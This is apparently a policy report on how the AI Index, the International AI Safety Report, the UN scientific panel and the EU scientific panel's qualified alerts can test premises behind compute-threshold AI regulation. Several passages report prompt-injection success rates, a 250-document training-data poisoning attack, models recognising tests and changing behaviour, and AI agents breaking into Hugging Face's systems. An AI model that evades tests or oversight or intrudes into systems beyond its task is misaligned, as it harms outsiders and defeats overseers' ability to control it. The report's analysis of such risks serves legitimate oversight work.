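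The 39-point difference is more meaningful. Arena's scores resemble the Elo ratings used in chess, and under the standard Elo formula the chance that people prefer the higher-rated model is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

The American model would therefore win about 56 of every 100 votes between the two. This supports the finding of a small gap, but only in how much people like the models' answers. The report also cites Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers can improve their rankings by testing several versions of a model privately and by training on data from the platform.

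### Industry members and data suppliers

Five of the 18 steering committee members list a company among their affiliations: Anthropic, Google, Salesforce, AI21 Labs and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The committee listed in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) also had company ties. Its members included James Manyika, who was then at the McKinsey Global Institute, part of the firm that supplies the adoption survey. He is still a member and now works at Google.

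Some of the data also comes from companies with an interest in the results. Microsoft supplies usage figures by country, and the report uses Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models. McKinsey, another source, advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits if they believe their competitors already use it.

Stanford HAI acknowledges that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the field's data, and says that the Index "remains independent". The report includes findings unflattering to its committee members' employers, which is some evidence against direct interference. It names Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose basic facts about their models, and publishes their low transparency scores. Industry ties could still affect which topics the committee chooses and which companies' data it accepts, and a reader could not easily detect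 this from the report.

### Which premises the Index can test

A yearly report works best for testing assumptions about things that change slowly. One such assumption is that regulators and researchers can learn enough about advanced models from what developers choose to publish. The fall in transparency scores and the missing safety results are evidence against this assumption, and a delay of several months barely weakens that evidence. Both findings strengthen the case for requiring disclosure by law.

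The Index adds less evidence on premise 1, that training compute tracks capability. It reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with just over 1/90 of Grok 4's parameters, performs about as well on several tests. But on the mathematics test the report uses as an example, the related model OLMo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, so the smaller model made three times as many errors. The comparison also uses parameter counts, which are only one factor in training compute.

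In a stronger example from biology, a genomics model with 200 million parameters outperformed another nearly 200 times larger. Both models are specialised, so the result does not refute a premise about general-purpose models, but it suggests that a compute threshold would be a poor way to find the most capable specialised models in biology.

For premise 2, that a threshold catches only a few leading models, the Index is a poor substitute for Epoch AI's own database. It counts notable models, many of which are far below the thresholds, and its snapshot is months old for most of the year. However, its Arena scores show that the frontier has become crowded. In March 2026, the best models from four companies were within 22 points of each other. Under the Elo formula, people would prefer the first to the fourth in only about 53% of votes.

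Yearly totals are least useful for testing premise 4, that risk to outsiders begins when a developer places a model on the market. A single well-documented case can refute that premise, as the intrusion at Hugging Face did in July 2026. If the next edition of the Index also comes out in April, the case can first appear there about nine months after it happened. The yearly total will count it as one incident, the same as a fake shopping website.

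## Expert reviews: the International AI Safety Report, its Key Updates and the UN panel

The AI Index mostly compiles other organisations' figures and leaves readers to interpret them. Expert reviewers interpret the evidence themselves, weighing conflicting studies and stating how confident they are. Two international groups do this for AI: the group that writes the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations. Both work mainly from published research, so they rarely add new observations against a premise, but they can give an informed opinion on whether the existing ones are enough.

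### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the Report to give them a shared scientific view of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs the Report. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025. The second followed on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The second edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

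A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The team then collected comments on the full draft from senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and an Expert Advisory Panel. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members, who give technical feedback only. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio had final responsibility. The team considered evidence that appeared before December 2025 and made no policy recommendations.

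Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a panel member, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary on Bengio's website.

| Region | Countries that nominated a panel member for the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
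| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Americas | Brazil, Canada, Chile, Mexico |

The United States is not on the list, although American developers produced almost two-thirds of the notable models of 2024. Nominating an expert also does not mean endorsing the Report, which, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

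The Report shares writers and data with the other public sources. Its writing team included Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Nestor Maslej of Stanford, who led the 2025 AI Index. Its charts of benchmark scores, training compute and training costs use Epoch's data. Its count of notable models comes from the AI Index, which based the count on Epoch's data. A compute figure that appears in both the Report and Epoch's database therefore has only one source.

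### Why a yearly report was too slow

The team began publishing Key Updates nine months after the first edition. The first update came out on 15 October 2025 and the second on 25 November, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025). Nothing seems to have followed the February edition. When the department updated those pages on 1 June 2026, it still counted only two Key Updates. By early December, the newest evidence in the series was therefore more than a year old.

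Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the First Key Update, explain that AI can change significantly within months and sometimes weeks. Reasoning models are their main example. The writers finalised the first edition in late 2024, when these models were new and nobody was sure how much they would matter. By October 2025, millions of people were using them every day, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, point out. Their article gives these figures for the best models:

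| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | By the First Key Update |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-written questions from over 100 fields | about 5% | about 25% |
| FrontierMath | about 10% | about 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | about 75% | 85% |
| Length of software and research tasks that models complete half the time | about 40 minutes | over 2 hours |

The Key Update itself uses earlier starting points for some of these comparisons. It compares a score of about 26% on Humanity's Last Exam in August 2025 with less than 5% for models released in early 2024. For task length, it gives 18 minutes a year earlier instead of 40 minutes in January. Both starting points imply that task length doubled about every four and a half months. The second edition gives a long-run doubling time of seven months, so the pace in 2025 was faster than the trend.

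### Gains without larger training runs

For compute thresholds, the cause of these gains matters more than their size. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in their article that the gains came "largely without the need for larger training runs". The First Key Update attributes them to reinforcement learning after pre-training and to more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers.

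This finding bears on premise 1, that training compute tracks capability. If capability rises while training compute stays the same, models below a fixed threshold will gain capabilities that lawmakers expected only in models above it. California's threshold at least counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but neither threshold counts inference compute.

The second edition includes a study in which researchers gave a single model, s1, different amounts of inference compute and tested it on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond. With more inference compute, it scored substantially better on both. Its training was the same each time, so training compute cannot explain the difference. Bengio and colleagues warn that adding inference compute may make thresholds based on training compute less effective.

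However, larger training runs still matter. The First Key Update notes that the four largest runs known at the time all belonged to models published in 2025. According to the second edition, a tenfold increase in training compute still tends to improve performance by a predictable amount. Some of the best models of 2025 may therefore have benefited from both larger runs and better techniques, and scores alone cannot show how much each contributed. The second edition also cites the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, but this adds no independent support because the comparison relies on Epoch AI's estimate.

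Bengio and colleagues also estimate that developers need two to six times less compute each year to reach the same performance. They write that progress at the upper end of this range could cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. But a sixfold improvement every year would compound to a factor of about 1,300 in four years. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in 2030.

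The same chapter says in one place that the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that they could grow roughly 3,000-fold. Both figures are consistent with fivefold growth each year, but the first covers three years and the second covers five. This growth affects premise 2, that a threshold catches only a few leading models, so an official forecasting how many models will pass a threshold should recalculate from the yearly rate and a stated starting date.

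### What the Second Key Update found about safeguards

The AI Act's duty to reduce risks also assumes that effective safeguards exist. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that safeguards improved during 2025 but that determined attackers could still get past them.

One common attack is prompt injection, which the update describes as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. Attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker who tried 50 times would succeed 97% of the time. A developer could then truthfully report that its safeguards stop 93% of attempts, even though they would rarely stop a persistent attacker. The success rates had been falling, but they came from the developers.

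Attackers can also interfere with training. In one study, 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts. Some research suggests that such attacks take relatively few resources regardless of the model's size.

At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These documents describe the tests and protections that a developer intends to use as its models improve. The number of frameworks doesn't show whether these plans work. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report found only limited evidence on how well risk management works in practice.

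The update also found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download open-weight models, and their safeguards are easier to remove. Even if a law makes the developers of leading closed models install good safeguards, open-weight models with similar capabilities may be available within a year.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly appointed 40 experts from all regions, who serve in a personal capacity, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. It is mandated to write yearly reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, along with thematic briefs on emerging issues. The reports should be relevant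 to policy without prescribing it. UN staff support the panel, but the UN does not review or approve its findings.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The International AI Safety Report is narrower. Its second edition dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

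The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines how OpenAI's AI agents came to break into Hugging Face's systems. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it presented practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations.

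### Speed and authority

At their fastest, the two groups publish about equally quickly. The table gives ranges because the sources date the evidence only by month.

| Publication | Newest evidence | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Key Update | Test scores from August 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 45–75 days |
| Report, second edition | Research from November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 65–94 days |
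| UN thematic brief | The intrusion in July 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 52–82 days |

Both groups can therefore respond to an important development in two or three months, but only if they decide to publish on it. Otherwise, readers must wait for the next main report. The UN panel's is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027. The panel saved time on its brief by releasing it unedited and promising to post revisions on the same page, so an official who cites the brief should record which version they used.

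The UN panel has the stronger political mandate because the General Assembly created it and appointed its members. The International AI Safety Report's mandate comes from a request by the governments at one summit and nominations from 29 countries. Neither group can require a regulator to respond, and neither tells governments what to do. Both can give a legislator evidence on whether the 10^25 threshold should change, but neither will recommend an answer.

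### What expert review adds

Expert reviewers can explain why studies disagree, whereas a database would only list the results. The First Key Update describes experiments at large companies in which developers with AI assistance completed 26% more tasks. In a smaller study of 16 experienced developers, those who used AI took 19% longer. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects the developers' experience, the complexity of their projects and the tools they used.

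Reviewers can also revise their judgement as evidence accumulates. The October 2025 Key Update described a small number of studies, mostly in laboratories, in which models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. The February 2026 International AI Safety Report stated that this had become more common, that reliable testing before release had become harder and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This expert judgement counts against premise 3, that tests before release reveal what a model can do, but refuting the premise would require a documented case.

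The second edition gives an example of a problem that standard tests missed. Researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models.

Honest, careful statements of uncertainty can be hard to use. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, from stalled progress to AI that matches or exceeds people at cognitive tasks, and treats all four as plausible. It also reports forecasts of whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI experts gave a median probability of 20%, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. These ranges can help officials prepare for several outcomes, but almost no result would contradict them.

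### What it loses

Reviewers depend on what others publish. The second edition acknowledges that leading companies have more capable systems internally than the public can use, and that outsiders know little about them. Expert review is therefore a weak way to detect when premise 4 fails, the premise that risk to outsiders begins when a developer places a model on the market. The UN panel's 40 experts could analyse the Hugging Face intrusion because both companies had disclosed information about it.

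Agreed wording can also remove useful detail. The preliminary report defines AI as machine systems that broadly "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares this wording, which he describes as the consensus of 40 experts, with older definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to objectives set by humans, and the AI Act refers to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The panel's definition mentions neither human objectives nor design. Salvaggio argues that this omission hides the people who build AI and could be repeated in policy. However, he also quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, so the omission does not extend to the whole report.

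The International AI Safety Report and the AI Act use "systemic risk" differently, which can mislead someone checking the Act against the Report's evidence. In the Report, the term means risk from widespread use, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Evidence relevant to the Act's systemic risks, such as major cyberattacks, is mostly in the Report's chapters on misuse and malfunctions.

"Loss of control" also has two meanings. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues defined it as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain control, and wrote that current systems could not cause this. The UN brief defines it more broadly, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July intrusion does not contradict the February statement, because people stopped the activity, but a reader who compared only the headlines might think the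 experts had reversed their position.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for a problem that affects every source of evidence about AI. Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel similarly warns that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

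The amount of evidence an official needs depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that a premise has failed, W the cost of keeping a rule whose premise has failed, and A the cost of changing a rule whose premise still holds. If the official has to decide now, changing the rule has the lower expected cost when:

p > A / (A + W)

If keeping a failed rule would be as bad as changing a sound one, the official should change the rule once failure is more likely than not. If keeping a failed rule would be nine times as bad, a 10% chance of failure is enough. If changing a sound rule would be four times as bad, the official should wait until the chance of failure exceeds 80%. Waiting can also be worthwhile if better evidence is likely to arrive before the harm does.

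Some developers have acted on incomplete evidence. After testing in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI could neither show nor rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so both companies released the models with stronger safeguards. Safeguards are easier to reverse than laws, so a lower standard of proof may be reasonable for adding them.

### Too alarmed or too cautious

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) say the UN brief exaggerates the risk of losing control. In their view, OpenAI's system did what its developers had built it to do. It had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules, so a harmful shortcut was the logical result. They object to language that attributes motives to software, and argue that companies' legal liability for misconduct already justifies action without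 relying on a disputed theory about catastrophe.

The panel anticipated some of these objections. Its brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" describe observable behaviour, not a humanlike mind, and attributes that behaviour to companies' choices. The press release calls neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson. The panel also discusses liability, but notes that it can be hard to prove what caused the harm or to define reasonable care, and that one company may be unable to cover very large losses. Tucker and colleagues reply that these caveats barely influence the rest of the brief, which mostly discusses technical controls.

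This dispute does not affect premise 4, because an unreleased model harmed an outside company under either explanation, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. If poor security was the main cause, better isolation of test systems should prevent most similar incidents. If training methods give models harmful goals, as the panel fears, isolation may become less effective as models get better at finding loopholes.

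Bengio's public statements are more alarming than the reports. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Salvaggio argues that warnings about existential risk serve as free advertising for AI companies because they make the products seem powerful. Even if he is right, the warnings could still be true. Some contributors to the first edition of the International AI Safety Report expected severe dangers within a few years, while others thought they were decades away.

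The Report's assessments of AI capabilities have so far been too cautious. The second edition cites a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 75% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had far exceeded that score even on the benchmark's hardest tier. The second edition also lists tasks that most experts agreed AI could not do, including mathematics problems that require new insight and projects that take several days. The FrontierMath result is strong evidence that the mathematics limit is out of date. Bengio and colleagues describe reviews of AI capabilities, including their own, as "static snapshots".

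## The EU scientific panel and its power to issue qualified alerts

The EU scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. If a majority of them agree, they can send the Office a qualified alert about a particular model, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. Regulators face no such deadline after the release of any of the datasets or expert reviews, including the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's work, which are addressed to all governments and require no response.

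### The two grounds for an alert

Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model:

- poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or
- meets the conditions in Article 51, which define the class of models with systemic risk.

An alert about a concrete risk might concern a model that criminals are using to break into hospital networks in several member states, regardless of the model's training compute.

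A classification alert concerns whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The compute threshold only creates a presumption, so the panel can argue that a model below it also qualifies.

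"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a point of contact at the provider. It may also include information the experts have gathered themselves.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the rules on alerts. It left Articles 51, 52, 68 and 90 to 94 as they were.

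### From draft to decision

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. Members may start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative, without permission from the European Commission or the panel's chair. The support they need for later steps depends on what they want to do.

| Action | Members needed, out of 60 | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|
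| Ask for a hearing with outside experts or companies | 3 | The chair, who may have the secretariat organise it |
| Ask for information from a provider | 20 | The AI Office |
| Send a qualified alert | 31 | The AI Office |

The regulation cites the possible consequences of an alert for the provider as the reason for the majority requirement. An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, not just of those who vote, so members who are absent or step aside because of a conflict of interest have the same effect as votes against. If 48 members vote and 29 support an alert, it has the support of 60% of the voters but falls two votes short of the 31 required.

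The panel's rules of procedure could ease this problem. They must cover voting by silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects before a deadline. The Commission has to publish these rules, but it had not mentioned them on its page about the panel as of the page's last update on 5 November 2026.

The panel sends an approved alert through a secure interface, where it can later correct or withdraw it. The AI Office's two weeks start when it has received a complete alert. If the AI Office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel has provided that information. Read literally, this restarts the two weeks instead of pausing them. For example, if the panel sends an alert on 1 March and the AI Office asks a question on 14 March that the panel answers on 24 March, the deadline moves from 15 March to 7 April. The regulation does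 not limit how often the AI Office can ask for more information.

In the end, the AI Office either uses its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or closes the alert. Before using them, it must inform the AI Board, through which the member states coordinate their work on the Act. The secretariat then consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures, with the rapporteur leading the work.

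The regulation does not require the AI Office to explain why it has closed an alert from the panel, which it might do quickly. The Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information. Since the July amendment, it must also give reasons when it declines a national authority's request to act against an AI system that the Office supervises, though the authority may have to wait four months for an answer.

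### What the AI Office can do with an alert

The Commission can ask the provider for documents under Article 91 and, through the AI Office, evaluate the model under Article 92. Article 93 lets it request measures from the provider.

The AI Office has stronger investigative powers after an alert about a concrete risk than after one about classification. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert", but refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. These evaluations are also limited to models already in the systemic-risk class. For other models, the AI Office would probably have to start by requesting documents from the provider. It could then evaluate the model if the documents were not enough to judge whether the provider was complying with the Act.

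Those documents may not be very informative. Only providers of models in the class have to assess systemic risks, so the provider of an unclassified model might have no such assessment to hand over.

An evaluation could go much further than outside tests because the Commission can request source code and access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means. It may also appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation, but must first check whether this work could compromise a task they are already doing for the panel.

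An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk under Article 52, which subjects the model's provider to the Act's heaviest duties. The panel cannot designate a model itself, and it cannot block a designation, since the Commission can act without an alert.

### Access to information from companies

The panel can obtain facts that public sources often lack, such as a model's exact training compute, but only with the AI Office's cooperation.

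Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request information from a provider after a "duly substantiated request" from the panel. The provider must reply, and faces a fine if the information is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The article limits these requests to the panel's tasks and cites Article 68(2) for them, but that paragraph lists the experts' qualifications. The tasks are in Article 68(3), which the Implementing Regulation cites correctly. The July amendment did not fix the error in Article 91.

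The rapporteur for a task must submit the panel's request for information from a provider, with authorisation from at least a third of the members. They must show that a refusal would prevent them from carrying out the task and that they are asking for no more than they need. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. Even after the provider hands over the information, the AI Office can refuse the panel access if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

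The need for a rapporteur could hinder alerts that members start themselves, because the Commission can appoint one for each task but does not have to. Members could therefore begin an alert without the Commission's permission but still need its help to obtain confidential evidence.

Confidentiality causes a further problem when the panel votes. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see what the provider supplied. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 of its supporters would vote without seeing that evidence. They could rely on their colleagues' judgement, but the three who had seen the documents might not be allowed to describe the most important details.

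All 60 members of the scientific panel can check public evidence, such as Epoch AI's compute estimate for an open-weight model, or rerun a published test. The panel also would not need the AI Office's permission to collect this evidence for an alert. Public datasets may therefore be more useful to the panel than its legal powers suggest, especially for models whose developers publish their parameter and token counts.

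### An alert concerns one model, not a rule

An alert under Article 90 has to identify a model and its provider, so the panel cannot send one about a rule, even if all its experts believe that 10^25 FLOP is a poor threshold. An alert about a model can still provide evidence against the assumption behind the threshold.

Suppose a company releases an invented model, Heron, with 20 billion parameters, all of which it uses for each token. The company trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

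6 × (20 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a quarter of the EU threshold. Even if the true figure were three times as high, at 7.2 × 10^24, it would still be below the threshold.

A panel member notices that Heron solves 62% of the tasks on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Three leading models, each trained with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, solve 55%, 60% and 64%. An independent laboratory repeats the test with new tasks to rule out leaked answers and gets similar results. The member drafts an alert arguing that Heron has high-impact capabilities, and 35 members vote for it.

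Heron would be a counterexample to premise 1, that training compute tracks capability, because its training compute is well below the threshold but it is about as capable as models above the threshold in an area the law is concerned with. The evidence would be the compute figure and the test results. The alert would add the judgement of 35 experts that this evidence justifies suspicion.

| What happens to the alert | What it adds about premise 1 |
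|---|---|
| The AI Office confirms the compute and the test results, and the Commission designates Heron for its capabilities | An official finding that supports the counterexample |
| The Commission designates Heron mainly because it has 50 million users | Little, because market reach is not capability |
| The AI Office finds that the company used 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Heron is no longer a counterexample, because it is above the threshold |
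| The AI Office closes the alert without giving reasons | Little, because the evidence may have been weak or the AI Office may have had other priorities |

An official who counts designations below the threshold would therefore need to know the reason for each one, and the same applies to alerts about a concrete risk. A small model with poor safeguards could pose such a risk without being especially capable, so an alert about it would not necessarily be evidence against premise 1.

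A single confirmed case like Heron would not refute the EU's presumption, and whether several would depends on how many other models were trained with similar compute. Two such alerts in a year would be serious evidence against the presumption if developers had released only four models with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, but would mean little if they had released 100 and the other 98 were much weaker than the leading models. Alerts do not provide this total, because the panel has no reason to send one about a weak model. Someone would have to count the models in that range using a database such as Epoch AI's.

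Alerts also provide little evidence about premise 2, that a threshold catches only a few leading models. The panel cannot issue an alert to report that a model above the threshold is ordinary or harmless. It could issue one about a model whose provider had not disclosed that its training exceeded 10^25 FLOP, which would increase the number of models known to be above the threshold.

Premise 3 is that tests before release reveal what a model can do. An alert could help refute it because the AI Office can ask for unpublished test results. These could show that a provider had tested for a dangerous capability and missed it, but the public might never see that evidence.

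Premise 4 is that risk to outsiders begins when a developer places a model on the market, but it is unclear whether the panel could send an alert before then. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A provider could use this exemption to contest an alert about an internal model.

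### How the panel could challenge the rule itself

Besides issuing alerts, the panel's tasks include advising the AI Office on which models have systemic risk and helping it develop ways to evaluate capabilities, including benchmarks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*. The panel could use an opinion on classification to argue that the compute threshold is out of date. The Commission would have to publish the opinion unless it contained confidential business information or trade secrets, or revealed the EU's strategic interests.

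An opinion could address the whole rule, but the regulation does not require the AI Office to respond to one within a set time, as it does for an alert. If the Commission agreed with the opinion and amended the threshold by delegated act, Parliament and the Council would normally have three months to object.

Designating models one by one could also make changing the threshold seem less urgent. If the panel sent an alert about Heron and the Commission designated it, Heron's position below the threshold would no longer matter. The threshold would still fail to cover the next small, capable model, and the panel would have to find that one too. This approach could work if such models were rare, but the panel would struggle to keep up with many of them because every alert needs evidence, a draft and 31 votes.

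### Independence from companies and from the Commission

During their two-year terms, panel members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and the Commission publishes these declarations. The AI Office can dismiss members who break the rules.

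The ban applies only during the term, so someone could leave an AI company and soon join the panel. Excluding all such people would keep out some of those who know most about how companies train and test models. The contract rule also leaves room for judgement. A chatbot subscription would presumably not affect a member's independence and regular paid advice to the chatbot's developer probably would, but a research grant could be harder to judge.

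The panel is not fully separate from the Commission, which selects the experts and appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation. The Commission also assigns members to tasks after consulting the chair. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, provide the secretariat, which proposes the panel's rules of procedure and must agree to them.

This arrangement suits the panel's legal purpose, which the European Commission's *Recital 151* describes as supporting the Act's enforcement, especially the AI Office's monitoring. But it could be awkward when the panel believes the AI Office has overlooked a model, because the panel would be sending its alert to a body that helps run its secretariat and could close the alert.

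The experts have some protection because they may not seek or take instructions from anyone and can start an alert without being asked. However, the Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative would apparently be unpaid, and most have other jobs. This could reduce the number of alerts even if nobody discourages them.

The European Commission lists the panel's 60 members, most of whom work in academia. Others work for public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48, must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and 49 are. The other 11 include experts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and China. The members' expertise includes cyberattacks, model evaluation and the measurement of compute.

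One of the Canadians is Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. His membership could help the EU panel learn quickly about new research. It also means that agreement among the three bodies is not entirely independent evidence, although Bengio has only one of the EU panel's 60 votes.

### Whether an alert would become public

The Implementing Regulation does not list qualified alerts among the things the secretariat must publish about the panel's work. The list does include opinions and recommendations that fulfil one of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3). Alerting the AI Office is one of those tasks, so a reasoned alert could arguably count as an opinion. But the regulation covers alerts in a separate chapter and requires a secure channel for them, which suggests that its drafters did not expect alerts to be published routinely.

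Publishing an alert might reveal how to get past a model's safeguards, or damage a provider's reputation over a suspicion that later proves wrong. These risks would justify removing details or delaying publication, but they are weaker reasons for never disclosing that an alert existed, particularly after the AI Office has closed it.

An alert that the AI Office closes without taking measures could leave almost no record. The regulation requires the Office to inform the AI Board before it takes measures, but not when it decides against them. Researchers may therefore have no way to find out how often the panel suspects models below the threshold. A yearly count of alerts, broken down by ground and outcome, would give them much of this information without naming any provider.

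### The panel's first six months

The European Commission began seeking panel members on 16 June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). Applications closed on 14 September, but the Commission did not announce the members until 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). By then, the rules for general-purpose models had applied for ten months without a panel, although the AI Office's enforcement powers did not begin until that August.

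The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed incidents in which companies lost control of models, whether people can still monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

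Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the incidents the first test of the EU's enforcement. The panel contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every containment breach by a model and whether it had affected the EU. They also had to explain how they had changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, one of the subjects of the October meeting.

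The Commission describes these as the AI Office's requests, so the panel does not seem to have used its own power to ask for information. By contributing questions, it influenced what the companies had to answer without needing 20 members to authorise a formal request. But this works only when the AI Office already wants to ask, and it does not guarantee that panel members will see the answers.

In mid-November, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës met the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, which represents companies, academics and civil society, to discuss how the bodies could work together. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and asked members to suggest topics for future work. Members also discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological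 and nuclear risks.

No qualified alert is public as of early December 2026. The Commission's accounts of the panel's work mention none, and no news report of one seems to have appeared. This is weak evidence that the rules' capability assumptions still hold, because the panel was still deciding on its initial work in late November and the public might not learn of an alert.

Under the formula for interpreting silence, the absence of a public alert is weak evidence that a premise still holds. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the premise has failed, a 30% chance that the panel would have sent an alert by now if it had, and a 50% chance that the public would learn of any alert. The public would then have a 15% chance of hearing of an alert after a failure, so hearing of none lowers the estimated chance of failure only from 30% to about 27%. An official at the AI Office, who would know of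 every alert, could lower the estimate to about 23% if there had been none.

### Resources and pace

Commentators have mostly described the panel's role favourably. The overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu says the panel plays an important part in enforcement, including by advising on new technical developments. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) reports that the Commission changed its October 2024 draft before adopting the final rules, including the provisions on how the panel operates, how members carry out their tasks and how much support national authorities receive.

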